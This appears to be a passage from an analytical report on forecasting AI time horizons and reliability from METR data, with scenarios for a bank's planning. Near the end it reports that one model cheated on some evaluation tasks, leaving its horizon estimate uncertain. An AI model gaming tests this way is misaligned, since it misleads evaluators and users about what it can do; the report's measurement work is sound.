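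Part of the kink may come from the measuring scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so claims of exponential improvement are partly claims about the scale. METR's scale is probably weakest between two and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises. The best models crossed that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so their horizons could have risen sharply without an unusual gain in ability. That could explain a burst around 2024, but not why horizons kept doubling quickly from one hour to 27.

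### The case for an S-curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) is the most direct challenge to METR's trend. It argues that a plateau is about as plausible as continued exponential growth. METR had said that an S-curve fitted to its data would have an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to data for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

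Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a typical error of about five minutes against the measured horizons, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But they fitted and scored it on the horizons in minutes, whereas METR fitted the logarithms. A 10% error is 0.4 minutes for a model with a four-minute horizon and 14 minutes for one with a 140-minute horizon. After squaring, the second error counts more than 1,200 times as much. The S-curve therefore fits the last few models closely, and the long earlier period of exponential growth has almost no effect on it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they scored the curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

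In the formula for an S-curve, the horizon at the inflection point is half the ceiling, which allows a rough estimate of the ceiling their curve predicted. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point with a horizon of 138 minutes on the task set they used, so the ceiling can't be much more than twice that, or about four and a half hours. GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes on METR's newer tasks, which would raise the ceiling to about seven hours.

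Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and METR's corrected estimate of its horizon was 12 hours. That alone did not rule out the curve, because the interval started at 5.3 hours and the estimate without METR's public tasks was just over seven hours. The 27 hours measured in November is about four times the higher version of the ceiling. For the curve to be right, METR's choices about tasks and human times would have to be wrong by much more than its critics have suggested.

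Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which two technologies multiply each other:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is a model's ability without reasoning training, and "reasoning" is the contribution of that training. Each follows its own S-curve. When one levels off, the other can still be climbing, so their product can look exponential for longer than either part. The paper proves a more general result for any number of evenly spaced S-curves. Their product grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly as the curves level off one by one, and flattens after the last inflection point.

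When this model is fitted to METR's data, the inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

This forecast has now failed too, unless the new tasks are badly misleading. METR's seven-month trend, starting from one hour in March 2025, gives about five hours in July 2026. By then both components would have been past the midpoints of their curves, so neither could more than double the horizon, and together they could never raise it above about 20 hours. In November 2026 the measured horizon was 27 hours and was still doubling every 3.6 months.

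The underlying idea has held up better than the dates. Ge and colleagues said that exponential growth could continue if a new breakthrough arrived, and someone could always add a third S-curve to explain the 2026 results. But then the theory no longer predicts when growth will plateau. Forecasters can still usefully ask which technique is driving the current growth and how much further developers can push it.

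### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons* links the faster growth since 2024 to rapidly rising spending on reinforcement learning, and forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

The reason to expect a slowdown is that reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than the computing budget it draws on. Suppose it starts at 1% of a developer's budget and grows tenfold a year, while the whole budget grows threefold. Its share rises to about 3% after one year, 11% after two and 37% after three. Another tenfold increase in the fourth year would take more than the whole budget. From then on, its use of computing can grow only about as fast as the budget.

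These starting figures are invented, but any small share that grows faster than the total must eventually reach the same limit. Developers could still find more efficient methods, so progress may slow less than spending growth does. As of November 2026, METR's time horizons showed no sign of the slowdown and were still growing about tenfold a year.

The timing of the earlier speed-up also fits this explanation poorly, because Korenblit's break falls in early 2024, months before o1-preview came out. But the chart has so few models that the estimated break could be several months off.

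### AI speeding up AI research

AI systems now help to build their successors. If each improvement shortens the wait for the next one, growth will be faster than exponential.

METR looked for this effect inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), relies on internal data and about 15 staff interviews. The report's central public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

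EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

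The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The 1.4 estimate matters more to a bank that can buy from any supplier, because such a bank depends on the best available model, not on Anthropic's record.

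METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers.

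More than one explanation fits the published scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit them well. When there are few points after the break, a larger jump (j) in the two-line formula can partly offset a smaller new slope (b′), and vice versa.

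A more fundamental objection concerns the cause of the speedup. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a discussion thread that was still active after METR's report, separates the index by company. Progress at OpenAI sped up about twofold in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and progress at Anthropic sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

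If Anthropic's progress sped up because reinforcement learning arrived there late, it should settle into a new, steeper straight line, then slow when spending can no longer grow faster than the budget. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should keep accelerating as the assistants improve. One year of scores is too little to distinguish a steeper line from the start of an upward curve.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But it is doubtful whether the acceleration will compound. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's report made Davidson much more confident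 in the first step, but only slightly more confident in the second. Researchers have to run experiments on a limited number of chips, so extra labour may stop helping. A twofold speed-up shows this limit has not yet been severe, but it could still become severe.

METR's horizons for public models show little sign that the doubling time has changed twofold, since the November figure lies between the two recent ones METR had calculated in January. The task sets differ, so the comparison can't rule out a modest acceleration, but it gives a bank no reason yet to use a doubling time much below 3.6 months.

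### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

A different warning of faster progress comes from pretraining, the first phase of training. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. To calculate it, the tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next at each point in the text, then averages the results. A lower loss means better predictions.

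*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the 13 models in that record and finds a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of four to ten.

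Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, interprets the record as evidence that pre-training has not plateaued. This contradicts Ge and colleagues' claim that base ability had permanently levelled off. Their claim was more accurate for the preceding years, when OpenAI's loss was relatively flat.

Capability indices show no matching break. On 5 December 2026, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich published a possible explanation, which the Swedish news site Techkoll described in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing longer answers and working notes, and the balance between these two strengths has varied across OpenAI's models. The Epoch index and METR's own index let models write at length, so a model can score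 well on them without a much lower loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a research note that had less review than its reports.

Pretraining loss can miss gains in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss does not depend on that later stage. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan also released, seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and the two companies used different test texts.

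The break at OpenAI may also be temporary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The models that followed could also use computing power that OpenAI couldn't exploit before. If so, the steep fall reflects OpenAI catching up, and it will end once the backlog is used up. This explanation fits the flat years before the break, but not why Anthropic's loss also seems to have started falling faster.

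A planner should not divide the doubling time by seven, because nobody has shown how a given fall in loss converts into hours of work, and the horizons and indices already include whatever the better base models have contributed so far.

### Errors in level and errors in slope

Since the time needed to reach a target H is D × log₂(H/H₀), a starting horizon that is too high by a factor of k makes the forecast date too early by

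D × log₂(k)

The formula no longer includes the target. The largest effect of biased human times in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is k = 2.3. At that value, the error is about four months when D is 3.6 months and about eight months when D is seven months.

An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date more when the target is further away. If the target is n doublings away and the true doubling time is D′ instead of D, the date is wrong by n × (D′ − D). Growing from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, which is a little over nine months if the doubling time is 3.6 months and 18 months if it is 7. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, and the gap between the two forecasts widens from nine months to 21.

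The next table compares the main possibilities, starting from 27 hours in November 2026.

| Assumption | Months to 167 hours | Months to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 9 | 22 |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less | 9 | 17 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months, but the true start is 2.3 times lower | 14 | 27 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months for six months, then every 7 months | 13 | 38 |
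| Doubling every 7 months | 18 | 43 |

Whether growth is exponential or faster hardly affects the projected date for the month-long task. If doubling times shrink steadily, that date comes less than a month earlier, because the task is fewer than three doublings away. A slowdown matters more, especially for the year-long task, whose date moves back by well over a year if growth slows after six months.

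If the target is more than about 65 hours, the choice between a 3.6-month and a seven-month doubling time matters more than a 2.3-fold error in the starting horizon. For shorter targets, the planner would gain more from a better estimate of what current systems can do.

Some errors affect both the level and the slope of a trend. The regularization mistake that METR (2026) corrected had changed the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. Suppose a trend has six doublings in two years, and a correction lowers the newest model's horizon by 20% but leaves the oldest model's unchanged. The trend loses about a third of a doubling, and the doubling time rises from 4 months to 4.2. If a horizon of one working month is 2.6 doublings away, the lower starting point delays its forecast date by a little over a month, and the slower growth adds about another two weeks.

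For a job that takes a specialist a working month, the two doubling times give a reasonable range of September 2027 to June 2028 for the benchmark date. If METR's human times are too long, a bank should add about four months to the early date and eight to the late one.

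## Checking the record of earlier forecasts

The September 2027 to June 2028 range for month-long tasks comes only from using two different doubling times. The errors in past forecasts are a better guide to how wide the range should be, because they also reflect factors the forecasters didn't consider.

### Scoring a dated forecast

The simplest score is the error in months, or how far the forecast date was from the actual one. Many forecasts instead give a level for a fixed date, such as 24 hours by the end of the year. Such a miss converts into months in the same way as an error in the starting horizon:

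error in months = D × log₂(forecast / result)

A positive error means AI arrived later than forecast, so a bank that trusted the forecast would have prepared too early, while a negative error means AI arrived sooner than the bank expected.

Forecasters should also state an interval. Coverage is the share of those intervals that contain the result, and for 80% intervals it should be about 80%. The same check works for single probabilities. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions from January. The author gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. If those probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the first five tasks and one of the harder five, though luck could easily change either count by one.

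The direction of the errors matters because a bank can correct a consistent bias. If forecast dates are always six months too late, the bank can make each one six months earlier. Shifting all the dates won't help if half are six months too early and half are six months too late.

A plain hit rate is harder to interpret because it depends on how bold the predictions were. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

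### A backtest from March 2025

In March 2025 the best time horizon was about one hour, and METR's main estimate was that it doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR also said the pace might have risen in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, though only six data points supported the faster pace. The table extends both trends from one hour, using a doubling time of four months for the faster one.

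| Date | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | Best measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.3 hours (GPT-5, on the old tasks) |
| November 2025 | 2.2 hours | 4 hours | 2.7 hours, then about 5 |
| February 2026 | 3 hours | 6.7 hours | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | 7.2 hours | 32 hours | 27 hours |

The seven-month trend reaches 27 hours in December 2027, which is 13 months too late. The four-month trend reaches it in October 2026, one month too early.

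METR changed its tasks twice during this period, which could explain some of the difference. The January 2026 change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the November tasks raised the latest result by as much, the comparable figure would be about 17 hours. The seven-month forecast would then be nine months too late and the four-month forecast three or four months too early, so the four-month forecast would still be more accurate.

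It would have been hard to tell at the time which of the two trends would prove more accurate. In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of two hours 42 minutes, which was closer to the seven-month trend. Claude Opus 4.5, released later that month, had a horizon of about five hours, above both trends.

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon that month was less than a third as long. Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, and concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.

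A forecaster in March 2025 who considered any doubling time from three to seven months plausible would have predicted between 7 and 100 hours for November 2026. That range contains the result, but its upper end is 14 times its lower end.

### Cotra's two forecasts and a poll at METR

Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40. In March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and ten months of the year left, Cotra replaced this forecast with a guess of over 100 hours. Cotra also pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, which are very precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months.

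The January forecast has been more accurate than the March one. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from the 27 hours that METR reported on 20 November, it will be about 35 hours at the end of December. On that basis, the January median was two months too late, but the result was within the forecast's interval. The March figure was at least five months too early.

The March forecast has a reasonable defence. Cotra made it on the condition that METR could still measure horizons on similar tasks, and doubted that it could. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November report that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". If the new tasks are harder than old tasks of the same length, the 27-hour estimate understates progress on the old scale.

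But the March forecast also relied heavily on one uncertain result. Working backwards from 27 hours at a 3.6-month doubling time gives just under five hours for February 2026, slightly below METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Either Opus 4.6 was well ahead of the trend, or METR overestimated its horizon, or the two task sets don't match. Record results are more likely than others to be inflated by chance, and a forecaster who restarts the curve from each new record carries that error into every later date.

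METR's staff did well with less information. In an informal poll in late 2025, when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max held the record, they gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Only 12 people answered the first question and 10 the second. Both probabilities were conditional on METR still publishing a comparable figure, which the staff thought only about 60% likely.

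If their views follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the two answers imply a median of about 22 hours and a standard deviation of about one doubling. The seven-month trend would have given about ten hours. The horizon has already passed 16 hours, and at the current pace it would pass 32 hours in mid-December.

### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

The broadest recent review is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd finds that the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

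Several of the questions come from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025. Todd's forecasts for the two benchmark scores in the table were higher than most.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% at end of 2025 |
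| METR horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026, and had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

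Todd's review probably makes the bias look larger than it is. It appeared in October, and many of the forecasts were for the end of the year. By October, events could already have shown that a forecast was too low, but nobody could confirm that one was too high until the year ended. Todd's median of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

The misses also share a cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace of 2024 would last, and Todd often forecast a pace between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have underestimated progress on every benchmark, so the five misses are much weaker evidence of bad judgement than five independent misses would be. Todd also admits reading a logarithmic trend as linear, which made a rise from 10% to 12% seem equivalent to one from 2% to 4%.

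Forecasters did better on a different set of questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were also about right on RE-Bench and fairly close on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Epoch AI's group expected a higher FrontierMath score for 2025 than Todd later expected for 2026, so the choice of forecasters can affect a survey's results more than its date does.

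Both reviews find that the larger errors in benchmark forecasts were underestimates. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. If a bank moves its benchmark dates earlier because of this record, it has no equivalent reason to move its routine-use dates by the same amount.

### The AI Futures Project's changes of date

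The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has published dates for much larger milestones. None of those dates has arrived, so nobody can yet measure how many months off they are, but the group's revisions show how far a careful forecast can move in under two years.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. The group considered that the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing, and readers should treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Kokotajlo attributed the shift mainly to colleagues' argument about the gaps that remain between passing benchmarks and automating real work. By August 2025, after a conversation with Greenblatt, Kokotajlo had moved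 the median to the end of 2029.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's April model had, mostly because the group had improved how it modeled AI speeding up AI research.

In their February 2026 review of the group's scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion by Todd's figures.

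The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. METR had published its shorter doubling time and its result for Opus 4.6 that quarter.

In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their dates slightly and added two ways of estimating them, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. They had become dissatisfied with time horizons because nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder. A bank has the same difficulty when it tries to work out how many hours a model's time horizon must be before the model can review alerts.

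The November revision was the most abrupt. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. All the forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of that happening before 2029.

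An event with a stated probability below 4% doesn't prove that a model was overconfident, especially as METR would not have been surprised by a much smaller speed-up. But when one report moves a group's dates by a year or more, the group's earlier intervals were probably too narrow. Kokotajlo's dates went from 2027 to the end of 2029 and back again, though the moves are not exactly comparable because the milestones differ between updates. A bank that reset its plans each time would have returned to its original dates after a lot of work.

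Surveys of AI researchers have been even less stable. Sarma and colleagues note that the median forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey.

### How fast uncertainty should widen

Few AI forecasts have resolved, so older research on technology trends is useful. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. They forecast each technology's costs from past dates, using the trend of the previous five yearly changes, and compared the results with the actual costs. They made 6,391 forecasts this way, looking up to 20 years ahead.

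Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Let K be the typical size of a yearly shock, τ the number of years ahead, and m the number of yearly changes behind the estimated trend. The typical error then grows in proportion to

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the square root comes from the accumulating shocks, which would occur even if the forecaster knew the true pace. The second comes from misjudging the pace, and it becomes the larger term at long range because the same mistake repeats every year. After Farmer and Lafond adjusted for each technology's K and allowed for shocks tending to persist from one year to the next, errors from very different technologies followed much the same distribution.

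They also found that faster-improving technologies are less predictable. As a rough rule, K was about three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, so error rates for slow technologies don't apply to AI. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes an earlier finding that the square root of the logarithmic error typically grows by 2.5% a year, but that estimate came largely from products whose costs fell by a few per cent a year.

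Forecasting from a different driver of progress may not improve accuracy much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. AI forecasts based on computing power and those based on time may also err together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

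For AI time horizons, one doubling is a plausible value of K because it is roughly the one-year uncertainty implied by the METR staff poll, but it may be too small. Farmer and Lafond's fitted curves, extended to tenfold annual growth, give between 1.3 and 2.6 doublings, though no technology in their data improved nearly that fast. If K is one doubling and m is five, the value of m used in their tests, an 80% interval extends 1.53 × √(τ + τ²/5) doublings either side of the forecast. The 1.53 comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the few years of data.

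| Time ahead | 80% interval for the horizon | 80% interval for the date, at a 3.6-month pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 times lower to 3 times higher | 5 months earlier to 8 months later |
| 2 years | 6 times lower to 6 times higher | 7 months earlier to 12 months later |
| 3 years | 10 times lower to 10 times higher | 10 months earlier to 16 months later |

The late side is longer because the uncertainty keeps growing while the bank waits. If K is 1.3 doublings instead of one, the one-year factor rises from about 3 to 4.5.

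An interval this wide would have included the measured result in the March 2025 backtest. The seven-month trend predicted 7.2 hours for November 2026, so the interval would have run from 1.5 to 35 hours, and METR measured 27. The forecast was poor, but a bank that had planned for the whole interval would have been prepared for that result.

The 3.6-month doubling time already includes the faster growth that most of the recent benchmark forecasts missed. Moving today's dates earlier because those forecasts predicted dates that were too late would count the same evidence twice.

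For a task that takes a specialist a working month, the 80% interval around the September 2027 date runs from May 2027 to April 2028. A return to the seven-month pace would push the date to June 2028. The formula only partly allows for a lasting change in trend like this, so a bank should plan for a benchmark date between May 2027 and June 2028, and add to that range the allowance for errors in METR's human times.

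## Converting a success rate into the reliability a function needs

The forecast of May 2027 to June 2028 for month-long tasks is for a 50% success rate. A system that meets it would still fail half of those tasks, and few banks could use it. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly when reliability is critical and results are hard to check.

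A planner therefore needs the date on which the horizon at a higher success rate reaches the length of the job. If T50 is the 50% horizon, Tq is the horizon at success rate q, and both double every D months, then Tq reaches any given length later than T50 does by

delay = D × log₂(T50/Tq)

METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates and expects the same at higher rates, which supports using one doubling time for both T50 and Tq. The hard part is estimating the ratio T50/Tq when nobody has measured Tq.

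### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest way to estimate it. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes counted in human time. Its success rate then halves with every additional T50 of task length, as a radioactive sample does with every half-life:

success = 2^(−t/T50)

An agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete 71% of six-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 25% of 24-hour tasks.

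A long task can be treated as a chain of steps in which one bad step ruins the result. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that reproduces METR's data, gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time but gets through 20 steps in a row only 36% of the time.

Solving the formula for task length gives Tq = T50 × log₂(1/q). At 80% success the multiplier is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. At 99% success it is 0.0145, or 1/69. With a 3.6-month doubling time, 99% success would arrive 22 months after 50% success on tasks of the same length.

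METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 don't fit a constant failure rate well. In February 2026 METR reported time horizons of about 14.5 hours at 50% success and about one hour at 80%, a ratio of 14, where a constant failure rate gives three. After METR corrected a regularization mistake, the 50% horizon is now 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, a ratio of 10.3. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be nearly four hours.

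The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An agent soon fails the tasks that are hard for it, and the tasks it is still working on after several hours tend to be ones it can do. Across a mixed set of tasks, it fails short ones more often than the formula implies and long ones less often. Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on, and found that it fell for every AI model in METR's data.

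### From 80% to 99%

METR's logistic curve has a second parameter, β, so it can pass through both of the Opus 4.6 figures. Solved for the task length, it is

Tq = T50 × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

The fraction (1 − q)/q is 1/4 at 80% and 1/99 at 99%. The 50% horizon of 12 hours is 10.3 times the 80% horizon, which makes 1/β about 1.68. Since 99 to the power of 1.68 is about 2,250, the 99% horizon is 12 hours divided by 2,250, or roughly 20 seconds. The constant-failure formula gives ten minutes.

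The next table repeats the calculation for other models. The 50% and 80% horizons are METR's, as Metavert lists them, and the last two columns follow from the two formulas.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 99% horizon, constant failure rate | 99% horizon, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 | 4 minutes | 45 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 | 5 minutes | 80 seconds |
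| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 | 10 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 | 5 minutes | 45 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 | 15 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

All six ratios are above the 3.1 that a constant failure rate implies, so the Opus 4.6 result isn't one unlucky measurement. The ranking of the models also changes with the success rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro has about half the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 but a longer 80% horizon. A bank that chose between them on the 50% horizon might well get the less reliable system, although the intervals for the 80% horizon (52 to 159 minutes for Gemini, 27 to 170 for Opus) overlap too much to be sure.

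The choice of curve then changes the dates. These are the delays after the 50% date, at a 3.6-month doubling time:

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 10 months | 19 months |
| 98% | 18 months | 34 months |
| 99% | 22 months | 40 months |
| 99.9% | 34 months | 60 months |

With METR's original figures for Opus 4.6, the logistic curve gave a 50% horizon about 6,000 times as long as the 99% horizon, and the delay was 45 months. Correcting one line of statistical code moved the 99% date by about five months, with no new tasks tested.

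We can roughly check the 80% lag against actual models. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 214 minutes (about 3.6 hours) in August 2025. The early version of Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon nearly as long, 3.1 hours, in April 2026. That lag of about eight months falls between the table's two figures. No such check exists for 99%.

This example assumes that an analyst reviews an alert in an hour and that the software results carry over to alerts. Starting from the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November 2026, the constant-failure formula predicts 99% success on one-hour tasks in April 2027. The logistic curve predicts it in October 2028 with the slope for Opus 4.6, or in December 2027 with the slope for Mythos Preview. All three dates use the same starting point and doubling time.

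### Why the curves can't settle the 99% date

A few failures on very short tasks flatten METR's logistic curve, which distorts the 99% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. When METR recalculated without those failures, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The implied 99% horizon would rise from 20 seconds to about four minutes.

If a model gets better only at very long tasks, its curve flattens. METR warns that this can lower the model's 80% horizon even though it has got no worse at short tasks.

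METR also tried a version of the curve that never rises above 99.5%, partly because research suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. If a system has such a ceiling, it has no 99.9% horizon, however capable it becomes at long tasks. If the ceiling is 98.5%, it has no 99% horizon either. The delays in the table would then be meaningless, and the bank would be waiting for developers to remove the errors that the system makes even on trivial tasks.

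Several of the 99% estimates may also be very sensitive to the exact success rate required, because they fall in or near the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes. If two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard, a system might succeed on 99.1% of the shorter ones and 98.9% of the longer ones. Its 99% horizon would lie somewhere in between, but changing the requirement by 0.2 points could move it from one end to the other, a factor of 15, or 14 months of progress at the current pace.

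METR estimates that measuring the 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. The estimate is plausible because a system that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

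What testers count as success also matters. METR could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. A bank would have to use the lowest figure, since an alert closed with made-up evidence is an error.

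### Are the 80% horizons ten times too long?

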